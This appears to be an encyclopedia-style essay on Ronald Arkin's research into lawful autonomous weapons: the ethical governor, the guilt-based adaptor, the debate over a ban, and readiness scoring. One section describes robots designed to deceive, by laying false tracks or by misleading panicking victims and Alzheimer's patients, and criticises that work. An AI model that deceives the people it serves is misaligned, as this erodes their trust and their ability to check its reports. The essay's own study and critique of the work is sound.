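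The robot also has to understand what is happening in front of it. Arkin acknowledged to Ubois that a situation can be unclear even when the law is clear, and a robot has to see through the "fog of war" as a soldier does. He dealt with this partly by limiting where robots would fight. In his notes for The World, he imagined them working alongside troops in "the war after next" on specialized tasks, such as countering snipers or clearing buildings. He meant them for total war, away from high concentrations of civilians. This limit makes the robot's task easier but removes much of the benefit, since a robot can save few civilians where few are present. It is also hard to reconcile with clearing buildings, where civilians may be hiding.

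Sparrow's main objection, as Arkin, Wagner and Duncan described it, was that someone must be answerable for any war crime, and that it would be unjust to blame a commander for what a fully autonomous robot did. They replied that militaries already use weapons that apply lethal force with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun that defends ships, and that people do not generally consider these unethical. They also designed software that makes an operator read and accept, one by one, the rules that authorize a robot to kill on a given mission. They admitted it would be "naïve" to expect this to settle every case.

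Their design makes it easier to find the person who accepted responsibility. Whether it is fair to blame that person depends on how well he could predict the robot's behavior. Arkin and his colleagues therefore wanted rules that a person can inspect, and advised against using neural networks and similar learning methods in the ethical parts of the software. Their approach is much weaker for a weapon that learns its firing rules from data, because its operator may have nothing comparable to read before accepting those rules.

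Even if every premise holds, the conclusion does not quite follow, because software that checks an attack against the law could also warn a human soldier or block the soldier's weapon, without choosing targets itself. In *Ethics and Autonomous Systems* (2016), Arkin compared lethal robots to driverless cars, since he considered human beings the greatest danger to bystanders in both cases, and called the present level of civilian deaths "utterly unacceptable". But he allowed for alternatives, adding that if robots were not the answer, people had to find some other way to protect civilians.

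Some critics think it wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill, however well it performs. In a review of the arguments for and against autonomous weapons, Pekarev counts whether people can hand life-and-death decisions to an artificial agent as a fundamental question. Arkin's essay mentioned the related worry about human dignity and then returned to the number of civilian deaths, but a lower death toll does not answer the objection in principle.

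### His views on a ban

In 2007 Arkin told Ubois that an international agreement might one day ban autonomous robots from the battlefield, and added, "I am not averse to that." He did not expect a ban soon and was not going to "sit on [his] hands" in the meantime. He repeated in the 2011 article that he was not averse to one. In 2013 he was an invited expert at a consultation in Florence with the UN's special rapporteur on the subject, where he chaired a session on human responsibility and the sanctity of life.

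By 2015 he was publicly arguing against an immediate ban on warfighting robots. That year the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published his article "Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties, So Calling for a Ban Now Is Premature". After a debate held by the Association for Computing Machinery, he wrote the reply to an article in favor of a ban. In 2019 he and six co-authors, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, published "A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation".

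Arkin's emphasis changed more than his principle. When he called a ban "premature", he was objecting to its timing, and in the 2016 essay he still allowed for one "if deemed necessary". But his position does not fully account for a drawback of waiting. Evidence on whether robots spare civilians will probably come from armies that have already deployed them and will then have more to lose from a ban.

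In the same essay he wrote that progress at the UN talks in Geneva was "slow at best" and that a consensus might never emerge. Countries could not agree on what a lethal autonomous robot was. Arkin thought such weapons had existed for decades and called them the next generation of precision-guided munitions, while others said nobody had built one yet. He noted that almost everyone supported "meaningful human control" but disagreed about what it meant.

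Ten years later, when countries met in Geneva in November 2026, the United States, Russia and Israel were still resisting legally binding rules, according to Foulkes's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the meeting ended with a weakened agreement that left open whether future measures would be binding. Russia blocked formal negotiations on a treaty, and the 128 countries will continue talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Arkin's 2007 forecast that no ban would come soon has held for 19 years. But the outcome depends heavily on a few governments, which is a reason to doubt that the technology alone made it inevitable.

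### His view of long-term AI risk

Arkin has been much less worried about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. "The sky is not falling," he wrote in the 2016 essay. He expected people to have plenty of chances to destroy themselves by other means before any "singularity", the hypothetical point when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. He was glad that "smart people" were thinking about it, but considered present dangers far greater. Of these, he discussed driverless cars, lethal robots, and robots built for intimacy.

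He did not estimate how likely the singularity was or when it might come, so he gave little support for this judgment about priorities. In the same essay he warned that people were creating autonomous technology faster than they could understand or regulate it. Many who fear more advanced AI start from the same observation and differ from him mainly on how far ahead to look. He has since joined the discussion of more advanced systems, and in August 2024 he sat on a panel in Las Vegas called "The Race to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human mental abilities).

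## Building ethical limits into robots

Arkin first published his design for an armed robot that obeys the law in a 2007 Georgia Tech technical report, and then in a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). On the publisher's page, Routledge's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a 2010 review from the journal *Industrial Robot* recommends the book to the general public as well as to specialists. In his final report to the Army, Arkin called the software an artificial "conscience". It adds four parts to the hybrid architecture he already used:

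- The ethical governor checks each lethal action that the rest of the software proposes, and blocks or changes it if it breaks a rule.
- Ethical behavioral control builds the rules into the robot's behaviors, so that they propose only lawful actions in the first place.
- The ethical adaptor takes weapons away from the robot after it has done unexpected harm.
- The responsibility advisor is the software that has an operator accept the robot's rules before a mission.

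Arkin's group built prototypes of the governor, the adaptor and the advisor, all in simulation. The final report lists no prototype of ethical behavioral control.

### How the governor decides

The governor takes its name from the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the robot's control program and its weapons, and its default is not to fire. The robot needs authorization to use lethal force, a military reason to use it and an operator who has accepted responsibility. Then, each time the control program proposes an attack, the governor goes through five steps:

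1. It turns sensor readings, the mission map and outside intelligence into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It compares the robot's certainty about what the target is with a threshold for that mission. If the certainty is too low, the robot holds fire and can move to get a better look.
3. It checks every active prohibition. Some come from the laws of war and stay in memory from one mission to the next, while others come from the current rules of engagement. If a single one applies, the robot may not fire.
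4. It looks for an obligation to fire, which only the rules of engagement can supply. If it finds none, the robot may not fire.
5. It searches for a weapon and a firing position that would stop the target without too much harm to civilians and their property. If it finds none, the robot may not fire.

When the governor blocks an attack, it sends the reason to the robot's planner and to the operator. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies the target as a noncombatant and asks friendly forces to take that person prisoner.

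In symbols, the robot may fire only if this is true:

A ∧ (λ ≥ τ) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ … ∨ fₘ) ∧ (o₁ ∨ … ∨ oₙ) ∧ D

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A stands for the three conditions on the mission, λ for the robot's certainty and τ for the threshold. Each f is a prohibition that applies, each o is an obligation that applies, and D means that the search in step 5 succeeded. In their 2012 paper, Arkin and colleagues express the aim more generally, saying that no response the robot carries out may belong to P-unethical, the set of all unethical lethal responses. The governor replaces any response in that set with an acceptable alternative or with the null response, which means doing nothing.

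Under the obligation rule, a robot with an empty list of obligations never fires, whereas a soldier may often shoot at a lawful target without a specific order. The robot also lacks a soldier's freedom to spare someone. Arkin's scheme has no category for attacks that are allowed but optional, so the robot attacks once every check succeeds.

### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan tested the governor in MissionLab, the laboratory's simulator. A simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs flew a fixed route with permission to attack enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. The researchers set the drone's control program to attack every enemy it recognized, so only the governor could restrain it.

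In the first published case, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The cemetery lay inside a kill zone, but it counted as a cultural landmark, and one rule prohibited attacks on targets near such landmarks, so the governor blocked the attack and reported the reason.

In the second case, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applied, and an obligation did: "Enemy convoys must be engaged." The governor therefore went on to choose a weapon. It used these figures, which the team made up for the test:

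| Weapon | Effectiveness against a small convoy | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

A second invented table set how much collateral damage was allowed for each target, based on its military necessity on a scale from 1 to 5. Level 1 allowed none, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount. Targets in this mission area were at level 2.

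The governor began with the most effective weapon, the bomb, and tried one release position after another. It rejected positions from which the blast would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It then allowed the drone to drop the bomb from a position that spared both buildings and kept expected civilian casualties low, though anyone in the taxi might have died.

A missile might have spared the taxi, but the governor never considered one. Its published algorithm moves to a less effective weapon only if the current one would do unacceptable harm, so it finds the least harmful position for the first acceptable weapon and stops. Arkin wanted the search to carry out Walzer's "double intention", which requires an attacker to accept some disadvantage to reduce civilian deaths. The algorithm fits poorly with that principle, which here would have meant accepting a much lower chance of stopping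 the convoy. A different search order could fix this, but somebody would still have to decide how much military success to give up to protect civilians.

The programmers also worded the rules for protected places differently in the two cases, so being near a cemetery was enough to rule out an attack, but being near a hospital was not if the blast missed the building.

In both cases the governor did what its rules required. These were demonstrations, and the team reported no error rate. Each began after the drone had correctly identified the enemy, so they show that the governor's logic works when its information is correct.

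### Simulated guilt

After each attack, a robot with the ethical adaptor compares the damage it expected with the damage that it and any ground forces find. If the actual harm is worse, the adaptor adds to a number called guilt, which cannot fall during a mission unless an operator intervenes. Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot feels nothing. As the number rises, the adaptor switches off weapons, starting with the most destructive.

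In their worked example, an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit, expecting no harm to civilians. Ground forces find two dead noncombatants, and the robot sees that a nearby civilian building is badly damaged. The program gives 1 point for each noncombatant death, 50 because the deaths exceeded what the target justified by one step, and 25 because the building damage did too. It then multiplies the total by 0.75, the factor for a mission of medium importance:

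0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This is enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacks a second target with missiles and again kills more noncombatants than expected. Guilt reaches its maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon. The helicopter can still scout, but it can't fire again until people review the mission or an operator overrides the block and takes responsibility for doing so.

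The team called the weights arbitrary placeholders, but they show the kind of choice a designer has to make. A single friendly casualty raises guilt to the maximum, while a noncombatant death already deemed acceptable for the mission adds at most 1 point. The multiplier falls to 0.5 for a very important mission, where the same two deaths and damaged building would add only 38.5 points. The governor already allows more collateral damage for more important targets, so military importance loosens the limits twice.

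The adaptor depends on somebody noticing the harm. In the example, ground forces happened to be nearby, but if a drone far from friendly troops killed someone in a building, the adaptor might never register the death.

### What the robot has to know

The central objection to the design is that its rules help only if the robot can tell combatants from noncombatants and judge what harm is proportionate. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged the first difficulty, writing that accurate target discrimination was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", but they assumed in their research that engineers would eventually achieve it. They expected robots to outperform people because robots compute faster, can carry more kinds of sensors and can combine data from many viewpoints at once.

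Those advantages should help a robot find a tank, but they help less with a man with a rifle, who may be a fighter, a guard or a farmer, because the difference depends on what he is doing and why. The certainty threshold doesn't remove this problem. If a robot is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% certainty, 1 in 20 of those targets is misidentified. If the robot is overconfident, the error rate is higher, and the governor has no independent way to detect this.

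Arkin's reply is to start with narrow situations that people understand well, such as his specialized missions away from civilians. But his best-known test case puts a convoy among a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi, so civilians are close by.

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* disputes the objection on different grounds, arguing that it treats reliability as a simple, easily calculated measure. That is a fair criticism of anyone who says flatly that these weapons are too unreliable, but it is equally a problem for Arkin, who needs such a measure to show that a robot does better than a soldier.

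Problems with proportionality are harder to fix with better sensors. The governor's table matches five levels of military necessity to four levels of damage, and people have to fill it in before the mission. The robot then applies their judgments consistently, including any mistaken ones.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) raised a more abstract objection from computer science. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes a case where one of two choices is clearly better morally, yet no program can work out which. It relies on Alan Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. They admitted that their case was artificial, and it has little bearing on Arkin's governor, which checks a finite list and holds fire when in doubt. Still, it shows that following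 rules can't guarantee the right answer in every situation, even for a machine that has all the facts.

### From the battlefield to patients and caregivers

Arkin and his colleagues thought the governor would need a different logic in homes and hospitals, because the laws of war are fairly clear about what is forbidden and required, while health care calls for deeper reasoning about duties and permissions.

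Arkin's main attempt to apply the idea to care concerned Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the muscles of the face. A patient who is interested or grateful can then look cold, and a caregiver may react badly. His laboratory at Georgia Tech had a project on this problem, "Don't read my face", which aimed to use a robot as a mediator. Jaeeun Shim and Arkin designed an "intervening ethical governor" for the project and described it in 2017. Its rules concern how the patient and the caregiver treat each other, and the robot steps in when one of them is at risk of losing their dignity.

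The governor for caregivers nearly reverses the military design, in which the governor stops a drone from acting and doing nothing is always safe. The caregiving governor has to make the robot act, and it fails if the robot interrupts a couple needlessly or stays quiet while one humiliates the other.

Family life also has no equivalent of the Geneva Conventions, so Arkin had to look elsewhere for rules. From 2019 he worked with Alan Wagner and the ethicist Jason Borenstein on robots that draw on several ethical theories. In their papers, they asked whether such a robot should follow ordinary people's moral views or experts'.

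### Robots that deceive

Arkin and Wagner also gave robots the ability to deceive, which fits poorly with this work. In one example, a robot hiding from an enemy has three corridors to choose from. It makes muddy tracks toward the center corridor, then hides in the left one. To decide when to deceive, the program scores how much the robot's outcome depends on the other party's choice and how far their interests agree. If dependence is high enough and agreement low enough, Arkin and colleagues say the situation "warrants" deception.

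This tests whether a lie would be advantageous, but not whether it would be right. Arkin built the governor to check whether killing would be right. The difference may matter little in war, because the law allows many tricks, though it forbids pretending to surrender in order to attack. It matters more in the team's civilian examples, such as calming a panicking disaster victim or getting an Alzheimer's patient to accept treatment. In those cases the robot is supposed to act in the person's interest, so a test that looks for conflict could easily give the wrong answer.

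A robot that can mislead people also makes it harder to trust the explanations that the governor sends to its operator. Arkin and his colleagues recognized that others could misuse the methods and called for professional societies to discuss whether to regulate them. His later work on robot deception includes a 2018 article on its ethics and a 2024 study that compared advice from people and from large language models on when a robot should deceive.

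### Measuring whether a weapon is ready

Arkin's most recent work is on how to test a weapon's behavior before an army uses it. DARPA funds the work through a program called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues in August 2025, proposes a scale of "autonomy readiness levels". Two of the paper's four authors worked at Lockheed Martin, an arms manufacturer.

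A weapon would get a separate score on each of the Pentagon's five principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. On responsibility, for example, 0 means that the proposed use is illegal and 1 means that it meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers stand for percentage improvements on that minimum. Letters can follow the number to show conduct beyond what the law demands:

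- A: the weapon actively tries to reduce harm to civilians (Walzer's double intention).
- B: it acts in ways that uphold military honor.
- C: it offers some assurance that the war itself is just.
- D: it can reason about context to help with hard choices, such as what to do about armed children.

A weapon with a score of 1A would meet the legal minimum and also try to spare civilians. The paper also discusses the long-term effect of an attack on the local population but gives it no letter.

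The score would depend on the mission's ethical difficulty, the weapon's ethical capability, and its ethical activity. Ethical capability describes the weapon's design and testing record, and ethical activity is what the weapon does in many simulated variations of the mission. The team would work out difficulty and capability before running any simulation. A large diagram called the "ethics knowledge graph" would connect this evidence to the overall claim that the weapon acts ethically. It would break that claim into smaller ones until each is simple enough to check.

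The example mission is again the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi. Arkin and colleagues described the scoring system as initial and labeled the graph "under development". They presented a plan for testing but no scores for any weapon. In April 2026 the same four researchers presented a paper on quantifying ethical difficulty at a conference in St. Louis.

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that nobody can benchmark ethics, because a benchmark needs a well-defined task and ethical tasks are rarely well defined. This objection applies less to the numbers in Arkin's scale than to the letters. Lawyers can disagree about the legal minimum, but they have treaties and orders to work from, while officers and philosophers have no comparable text that settles what honor requires.

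*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a system from another team, shows what such a score can look like in practice. It also uses autonomy readiness levels and the same five principles, which it breaks down into 135 things that a simulator can record. The team applied it to a simulated drone that searches for targets such as a mobile radar and reports them. For the task of spotting vehicles, they calculate "ethical difficulty" from the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. All four affect how hard it is to see, so this part of the ethical score tests vision. That is reasonable if most wrongful attacks begin with a misidentified target, but it leaves the weighing of lives against military gain to other parts of the test.

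The scoring could also mislead a commander who looked only at a drone's score, because failing the easiest test can raise it. The score is the difficulty rating of the easiest test the drone passes, and a separate confidence figure gives the share of tests it passed. In one example, a run that passes tests rated 30, 50 and 80 scores 30 with 100% confidence, while a run that fails only the easiest test scores 50 with about 67% confidence. Diller and colleagues keep the two figures separate so that failures stay visible.
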